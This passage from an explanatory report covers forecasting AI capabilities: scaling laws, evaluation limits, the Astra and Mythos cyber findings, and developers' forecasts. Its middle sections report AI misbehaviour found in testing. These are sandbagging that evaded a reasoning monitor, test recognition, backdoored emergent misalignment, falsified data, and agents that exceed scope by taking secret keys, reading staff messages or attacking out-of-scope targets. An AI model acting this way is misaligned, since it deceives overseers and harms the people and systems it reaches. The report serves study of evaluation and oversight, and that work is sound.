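where L is the model's loss, B is the chance level, A is the slope after the threshold and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They let E depend on the number of training examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

They fitted the constants using different numbers of examples, then lowered D, the number of examples, to the handful that fit in a prompt. The resulting E was their forecast of when an ordinary model, without the extra training, would start to improve.

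They tested this on four benchmarks where larger models had already crossed the threshold, so they knew the actual values of E. Each forecast was within 0.1, and some used only models trained with a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

An error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to a larger multiple of compute for larger models. By Hoffmann's formula, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 60 billion tokens would need about three times its training compute to lower its loss by 0.1, while Chinchilla would need about 30 times its own. Losses measured on different texts aren't strictly comparable, so these figures are only illustrative. If the method predicted loss equally accurately for larger models, it would be much less accurate about which model will be the first to cross the threshold. The method also needs a few hundred examples of the task, so someone must already have thought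 of the task and written them.

### How often the trends fit

Researchers who propose a forecasting method usually illustrate it with tasks where it works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) followed the simple curve that such methods assume. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, rose before falling, jumped suddenly, fluctuated, or showed no trend.

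Small experimental choices could change the results. Researchers who compare models trained on different data have to measure each model's loss on the same text. When Lourie and colleagues switched that text from web pages to computer code, the training data that had looked better for a reading test looked worse. Two studies also disagreed about CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. Scores rose and fell as loss improved in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had a different number of answer options.

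Some of the irregularity comes from the studies rather than the models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, but a clearer one in a study that covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues also used data from only two projects, with models far smaller than the leading ones, and they expect better methods to help. The 39% is not an estimate of the chance that a developer's forecast will succeed.

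*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) seems to contradict them, but both findings can be true. When the researchers plotted benchmark results against loss, every model fell on a single curve. Those results were averages over several benchmarks, in which irregularities in separate tasks can cancel out. For tests on which small models scored near chance, including GSM8K, the researchers also replaced the score with how well the model predicted the text of the right answer. An average of smooth measures may be predictable even when the score on a particular exam is not.

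A curve that closely fits past results can still forecast poorly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a training run and used them to forecast the score after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short description, every curve fitted the early data well, but the forecast from loss was off by 9.4 percentage points and the one from compute by 10.5. A forecast from a measure of how the model handled expert solutions to the task was off by only 0.3. On BoolQ, the errors were 11.1 points for loss, 3.4 for compute and 3.7 for the expert-solution measure, so the best predictor on one task wasn't the best on the other.

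Forecasts may go wrong partly because researchers choose a formula in advance. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network to make the forecasts instead. It takes a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens, and predicts its future scores. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a conventional S-shaped curve. People don't fully understand how the forecasting network works either, but they can check its forecasts.

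### Training by reward and thinking for longer

All the formulas so far describe pre-training, but developers now put much more effort into the later stage of reinforcement learning, which N and D don't describe. Two models with the same pre-training loss can end up with very different skills if one of them is then trained for months on mathematics problems graded by an automatic checker. Its loss on ordinary text may hardly change, since this training isn't meant to lower it.

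Longer thinking at run time also makes forecasting harder, because a model no longer has a single score. The same weights can produce a quick answer or one that follows thousands of tokens of reasoning. Meta's first step measured the probability of the correct answer straight after the question, which may be a poor guide to the probability after long reasoning. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, though this helps only if something can pick out the right one. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts, but a forecaster who uses it has to know how many attempts people will pay for.

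Researchers have begun to find scaling laws for reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve to a model's score R as the compute C spent on this stage grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the score rises. The ceiling depends on the training method, whereas the floor in a power law for loss depends on the data. Some methods levelled off at lower scores than others however long they ran. The researchers tested design choices on a model with 8 billion weights, then combined the best ones in a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip). A curve fitted to the early part of that run closely matched its final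 score.

This is the nearest thing to the GPT-4 result for reinforcement learning, though the forecast came from the start of the same run rather than from a smaller model. The early part also has to be long enough. While C is far below C_mid, the formula reduces to

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

and a high ceiling that is far away gives the same curve as a low one nearby. A forecaster can tell them apart only after the curve has started to bend.

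Work outside language models is at a similar stage. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026) covers programs that learn to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. Curves from small runs accurately predicted results with up to 100 times more compute. Here too, the choice of measure affected how predictable progress looked, and the curves worked much better when the researchers measured skill by Elo ratings, as in chess, than by average points scored. But in Craftax, the best program size did not simply grow with the compute available, and according to the study, the field still lacks a general principle for predictable scaling.

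### The error to expect one model ahead

No single figure covers every forecast, partly because the gap between one model and the next varies. The next model might use four times as much compute as the last one, or a hundred times as much. Suppose it uses at most a hundred times as much and the developer changes nothing else.

Its loss should then be very close to the forecast. On benchmarks where her existing models already beat chance, the studies by Hu and colleagues and others suggest an average error of about two to four percentage points, though a ten-point error on a single benchmark wouldn't be surprising, given what happened with HellaSwag and BoolQ. These figures come from open models much smaller than the leading ones, and some come from forecasts within a single training run, so the errors would probably be larger when forecasting a new generation of models.

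When all of a developer's existing models score at chance on a task, she can't put a useful limit on the error in her forecast for the next one. A prediction that the next model will still be guessing may be right, or it may be wrong by 50 points. Fine-tuning the existing models can give some warning of an improvement, but Snell and colleagues got that warning only in some cases, and for at most a fourfold increase in compute.

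In practice, developers usually change more than a model's scale. They also use new data, a new reinforcement learning method and a longer limit on thinking time, and each of these can make the model's results depart from the old curve. Developers can refit the curve using small runs that include the changes, as Meta did when choosing its mix of data, but this takes time and assumes that the changes will have the same effect at full size. All of these forecasting methods also require an existing test.

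## Skills and behaviour found only after training

Once a model exists, its developer can test its skills instead of forecasting them. But testers have to think of the right task and find a way of using the model that reveals the skill, and other people sometimes discover a skill before the developer does.

The classic example is GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outsiders in 2020. Bowman recounts that people found out only months after its public release that it did better on hard problems when they asked it to write out its reasoning. People also seem to have discovered only after training that it could pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a prompt could change performance. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems raised the score of a later version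 of GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7%, without any change to the model's weights.

### Why a test gives a lower bound

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. Solving a problem it hasn't seen before shows that a model has the skill, but failing doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, because the testers may have used a poor prompt, allowed too little time or left out a tool it needed. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its test results as a lower bound on what the model might do.

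A model's test score can rise sharply when the software around it changes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from a test of attacks on buffer overflows, which are bugs that let a program write past the end of its allotted memory. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them at first. When another team put different software around the same model, it exploited 71% in one attempt each and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the best a model can do.

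Refusals also make scores harder to interpret. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons. Astra got 63% right but declined to answer many of the others. If every refusal counts as a right answer, the score is 90%. OpenAI's threshold, based on experts' most common answers, is 80%, so whether Astra reaches it depends on how it would have answered the questions it refused.

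A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, but testers might not notice if a model sandbagged without being told to.

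### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tested Astra in September 2026 with two versions of the surrounding software. With the Standard version, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its internal reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each setting of how much the model reasons:

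| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If ARC Prize had run only the Standard version at the low setting, it would have published a score of 17.5%, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that the same model could score 98%. More reasoning does not always help, since with the Standard version the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

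The best figure to use depends on the question. ARC Prize compares models with the Standard version because that version treats every company's model alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that version and Astra 62.7%, after many outlets had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. But 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do, because a model has a capability if some way of using it works. A forecast of "Astra's score" that didn't specify the software could have missed one of Astra's two results by 37 points and still arguably been right, because it matched the other.

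### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training suggested its general capabilities would be very strong. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. It released an early version internally on 24 February and then saw a "striking leap in cyber capabilities" in testing.

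So the warning during training was about general strength, and the cyber finding came from tests of a working model. That doesn't settle whether anyone at Anthropic had expected the cyber finding. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say their greatest concern in internal testing was the model's ability to turn flaws into components of an attack and combine these into a complete one.

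Anthropic apparently didn't train the model on security tasks either, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article attributes the model's abilities to training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. This account is second-hand but plausible, because someone who understands a program well enough to repair it has much of the knowledge needed to attack it.

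Past trends would have been a poor guide to the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and puts the trend up to the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 15.7 points a year. At that rate, the score would have risen about 2.6 points in the two months between the models. The commentary estimates from Anthropic's graph that it rose about 8. The jump was much larger in one skill. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* reports that Opus 4.6 could turn a bug it had found in the Firefox browser into a working attack 1% of the time, and Mythos Preview could do so 72% of the time.

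The UK government's AI Security Institute found a smaller jump. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

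The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, so the result may overstate what it could do against a well-protected company. But the model was still making progress when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. It also failed to complete a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. A month later, a newer version completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance, but even one success on Cooling Tower showed that the newer version could complete it.

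### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, defines a Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal.

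On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and evaluations run over the previous few days. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of this evidence, and its largest planned run was still on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the first model at the Critical level.

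OpenAI based that last step on what Astra had done. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. Since those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also got a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file.

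The change of wording makes sense if tests give only lower bounds on a model's skill. OpenAI can use examples to show that a model meets the threshold, but to show that it doesn't, the company would have to know that no better prompt, extra tool or longer run would have produced such examples. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of danger, since it wrote the first version of its framework well before any model came close to the threshold. But the dates suggest that it learned how skilled this model was mainly by testing it.

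The UK institute's tests also showed that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra kept to a set constraint in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that this control grew during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and it is still looking for the cause.

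### When narrow training changes broad behaviour

Developers may also discover unexpected behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for some code and the answer contains a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about subjects that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were what they called misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving a bored user dangerous suggestions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. ("Emergent" refers here to behaviour that spreads beyond the trained task, rather than to skills that appear as models grow.)

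Models trained on secure code showed no such change, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example for a computer security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the change, and the researchers suggest that the change depended on the apparent intention behind the code.

They also trained a model to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It then gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model was fine.

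The 20% rate applies to questions chosen because they brought the effect out, and the rate on a broader set of questions was about 6%. The experiment is still good evidence that people could not predict the effects of this training by looking at the training data. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to judge a list of possible results, and those researchers found the real ones very surprising.

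### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. In 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but OpenAI reports that Apollo didn't regard this as substantial evidence either way, given how often the model recognised the tests and how short the testing period was.

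OpenAI tried to get round the problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced the next turn, with simulated tool responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, defined as something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked only why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read staff messages.

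Astra mentioned a test in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model mentioned one, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that recognising the test doesn't explain Astra's better record. But a model can recognise a test without writing that down, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail test.

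A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real. The UK institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), it attacked targets outside its task, for instance by using fake identities to get malicious code into an open-source project. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies. If it attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nobody can be hurt, the 12% exaggerates the danger. The institute doesn't yet know whether this is the case. It notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of bounds.

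When the institute changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI had also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its task while it struggled with hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. The institute's test and OpenAI's measured much the same behaviour in Astra, with results of 12% and zero respectively. OpenAI's test used only two planted targets, and the company warns that its zero result is limited evidence about other tasks.

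Good behaviour in one model doesn't guarantee it in the next, either. OpenAI had said that one of Astra's main improvements was staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within scope in internal tests.

### How much a clean result proves

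Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is found by solving

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. If 10,000 tests show no failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be zero, but the tests are also compatible with 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, testers would need about 3 billion clean trials.

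Apollo's results show why the number of trials matters. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 100 runs, as it did with GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of seeing no falsification at all would have been 0.9983^100, or about 84%. (Sol falsified data in 36 of its 100 runs, so for that model 100 were plenty.)

The variety of the trials matters too. Running one prompt 10,000 times gives a good estimate of that prompt's failure rate, but users will write millions of others, and a few of those may be far more likely to cause a failure.

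### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to get more out of a small sample, which they describe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Instead of recording only whether each query produced a failure, they estimated the probability p that it would. If the failure is a particular text, the model's own word probabilities give p directly, even when it is one in a million. They then converted each p into a score:

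s = −ln(−ln p)

Among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share scoring above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as that level rises. The researchers fitted this line to the highest scores in a small sample and extended it to estimate the score of the riskiest query in a much larger one.

For example, suppose that 1 query in 100 has a failure probability above 10^(−6), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10^(−4). (These figures are invented.) The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third for every tenfold increase in the number of queries:

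| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably see no failures. With this method, she could still work out that a million queries would probably include one that fails about 1 time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the researchers had used to make them, and most were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is impressive for events absent from the original sample, but a developer who expects 1,000 failures may see 10,000. The researchers also used queries written by a model rather than by real users. The extrapolation holds only if later queries come from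 the same mix as the sample, and an attacker who searches for a bad query changes the mix. Developers also have to identify a behaviour before they can measure its probability.

### How far better testing helps

Testing has caught many of these skills and behaviours. Anthropic and OpenAI recognised their models' cyber skills before release. OpenAI also wrote some of its tests of Astra's behaviour after training, so the model couldn't have learned to pass those tests.

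For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could be enough in principle, because testers only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Testers can work with versions that have had no safety training, or train a model on a dangerous task to see how good it gets. But they lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights, and they may not have it over a government with more money and specialists. Training a model on a task also requires examples, which nobody has for a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

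Barnett and Thiergart are more pessimistic about models that act on their own, because such a model might use skills that its testers failed to bring out. Testers can also have little time. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. A test at the end of training comes too late if the model does harm before then, and harm can also occur during a test, as it did when agents taking part in one attacked Hugging Face.

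Developers look for weaker forms of a dangerous skill in earlier models, hoping for a warning. This works only if the weaker form appears long enough before the full skill for someone to test for it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that this isn't guaranteed, because one improvement in training or in the software around the model could produce the weaker form and the full skill at once.

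## What developers say and forecast about their own models

Developers have more experience of such surprises than anyone else, and several have spoken about them publicly. It is harder to find a developer who says outright that nobody knows where the technology will be in two or three years. The closest wording comes from a journalist's article, *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* (Tom's Guide, May 2026), which takes company leaders' repeated revisions of their predictions as a sign that "nobody truly knows where AI technology is headed".

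### What they admit

Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 to aim its policy at "where the technology will be in 2-3 years", since AI might have changed radically by then (*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He was warning about the speed of progress, which he called predictable in the same passage.

Two months earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI had told another Senate hearing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) "may take a long time, I'm not sure" (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*). Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and later spoke for Anthropic, reminded a Senate forum that almost everyone who had thought their own work might be among the biggest developments in history had been wrong. He still thought the trends in AI justified serious preparation.

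Developers have also admitted that they don't fully know what their present models can do. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, on 10 March 2025, Amodei said that a company can test its models before release and let governments test them too, but can't truly know what they are capable of "until they're deployed to a million people" (CFR transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He had told the Senate much the same in 2023.

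In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compares the study of AI models to neuroscience, in which researchers discover small mechanisms but can't fully describe how the brain works as a whole. He calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments, and adds that "we are sometimes surprised by their results".

He also thinks the results are getting harder to interpret. Current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than others, and as a model outperforms people at more tasks, "it is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is". If he is right, extending a benchmark trend mostly forecasts the easily measured skills.

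Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to monitor it. One cause is models' growing control over that reasoning, which OpenAI measured in Astra. Models also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other models, which developers have to supervise, and they can do more without writing anything down. He believes that no company has solved these problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* summarises him as warning that AI is becoming harder for humans to understand and control. The summary is fair, but he is describing present methods and doesn't think the difficulties are necessarily insurmountable.

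On 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that even if a future AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*). They were arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

Some developers decline to put a number on the danger. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, the council's speaker asked a panel of company representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied, "I don't know," according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. She added that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable.

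### The forecast about code

The same people also make forecasts with dates. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months", and that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. His deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, judged the 90% forecast "False in the relevant sense". A short script can produce any number of lines, so instead of counting every line written anywhere, jessicata preferred to count the code that large technology companies actually adopt. AI probably wrote less than 90% of that in September 2025. One reader thought Amodei probably meant economically useful code, and suspected that the true figure was high even if the forecast was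 wrong. Another linked to an evaluation that found the forecast false even for lines of code at Anthropic.

By June 2026, Amodei was writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI had included forecasting, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that AI wrote "almost all the code" at such companies (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Neither gave a count. If Kokotajlo is right, something like Amodei's forecast came true at the companies that build the models, but it took up to eighteen months instead of six. Todd (2026) scored recent forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and similarly found company leaders slightly too optimistic.

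### The research intern

In October 2025, Pachocki predicted that OpenAI would have AI able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028. The Information called the prediction "very specific". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had met the first date. Pachocki published an essay the same day in which he hoped for a slowdown, and Kahn (2026) reported the two posts together in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

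OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results.

OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and announced the result itself. Part of its evidence comes from an AI classifier that judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, though OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is compatible with the definition, and human interns need help too, but a single correction could be anything from a small hint to the idea that made the project succeed.

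OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told a reporter in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, The Information reported. He is well placed to judge, but he also works for the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined a survey at Anthropic and found that staff opinion can be weak evidence on such matters.

The intern was a goal as well as a forecast, so OpenAI could work towards it. Pachocki says OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives this less priority because automating AI research is more urgent. If OpenAI did meet its date, that is good evidence that it can plan a year ahead, but weaker evidence that it can foresee what its models will do when nobody is steering them towards it.

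### A forecast about biological weapons

Amodei's 2023 testimony included a forecast whose date has also passed. Anthropic had spent six months studying whether AI could help with the difficult steps in making biological weapons, and found that the models of the time could fill in some steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extended the trend by two to three years and saw "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing steps unless developers added safeguards.

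His forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. In March 2025, he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's models were approaching the level at which they could help an unskilled person do what then required a PhD in virology, and that they might reach it that year. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had designed for that level, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them.

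Amodei's forecast appears to have got the timing right, by Anthropic's own judgement. But a forecast of a substantial risk is hard to prove wrong, and his applied only if developers took no precautions. Developers did take precautions, and finding out what an unprotected model would make possible would require a dangerous experiment.

### Moving dates for general AI

Forecasts of AGI are harder to grade, partly because companies define it differently. TIME reports what Amodei and Altman expected in 2023, and Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* reports Amodei's forecast from January 2025. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* tracks the dates that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given. Where the speaker gave only a number of years, the entry in the last column below is calculated.

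| When | Who | Forecast | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Amodei | "Human-level" AI possible in two to three years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| Late 2023 | Altman | AGI possible in the next four or five years | By about the end of 2028 |
| January 2025 | Amodei | Models gradually better than people at almost everything, over two or three years | Early 2027 to early 2028 |
| March 2025 | Amodei | Models as intelligent as Nobel prizewinners in many fields, in two, three or maybe four years | March 2027 to March 2029 |
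| December 2025 | Hassabis | AGI five to ten years away | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | AGI around 2030, possibly sooner | 2030 or earlier |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI two to three years away | 2028 or 2029 |

Amodei's earliest window for "human-level" AI ended in August 2026, and whether he was right depends on what "human-level" means. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. A month later, Hassabis said it was still at least two years away. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, and by that standard "human-level" AI did not arrive within Amodei's window.

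Amodei's predicted dates became later, but each was still roughly two to three years away when he made the forecast. He had also changed what he was forecasting, from a human-level model to one better than people at almost everything, so the later dates don't measure a simple delay.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, gave his March 2025 forecast a confidence of 70 or 80%, and said that if the technology stalled, people could spend ten years laughing at him. In a submission to the US government the same month, Anthropic said it expected similar systems in late 2026 or early 2027, which was earlier than the range Amodei gave. The submission forecast only that AI could do tasks that take a Nobel prizewinner hours, days or perhaps weeks, but a reader on LessWrong complained that it seemed to promise discoveries worthy of the prize.

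Between December 2025 and October 2026, Hassabis moved his earliest date for AGI two or three years closer and his latest about six. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine, citing progress with agents among his reasons. A forecaster who expects to move his date closer again should move it now, because his best estimate should include what he already expects to learn. If his estimates were unbiased, slow progress would be as likely to surprise him as fast progress. Three estimates are too few to show a bias, and Hassabis has moved in both directions, since in January 2025 he had put AGI "probably a handful of years away".

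Some pending forecasts will be easier to check than others. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicted at Oxford that companies run entirely by AI would be earning millions of dollars within 18 months, and that AI could design its own successors by the end of 2028. He also expected AI to help make a Nobel-winning discovery within 12 months, as tportal's *Suosnivač Anthropica* reports. That discovery could be made on time without anyone knowing it would win, because the committee often takes decades to award a prize. Altman told a German newspaper in late 2025 that he could imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", according to Fortune (2025). He gave no date by which the forecast could be proved wrong.

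### Too fast and too slow

Altman expected AI to remove entry-level office jobs sooner than it did, and by May 2026 he had said he might have overestimated the speed. His forecast was about employment rather than what models can do. Tom's Guide adds that some executives expected agents to automate large parts of office work soon, but a year later agents were still mostly early experiments for many users. The article attributes the slower pace to unreliable answers, legal worries and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work.

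Anthropic underestimated demand for its own models. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, from roughly zero to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and it planned its computing capacity for another tenfold year. Amodei said in May 2026 that revenue and usage had instead grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter. If that rate is compound, they grew about 3 times in the quarter (80^(1/4)), compared with a planned 1.8 times (10^(1/4)), which would put demand nearly 70% above plan within three months. The company knew its models better than anyone else did, but to forecast demand it also had to guess what millions of customers would do.

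Developers have underestimated capability too. In 2025, OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By November 2026, The Business Times was reporting that models were proposing solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. "Very small" now looks too cautious, though nobody has formally graded the forecast, and how far a solved mathematical problem counts as a discovery is debatable.

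### What only developers can see

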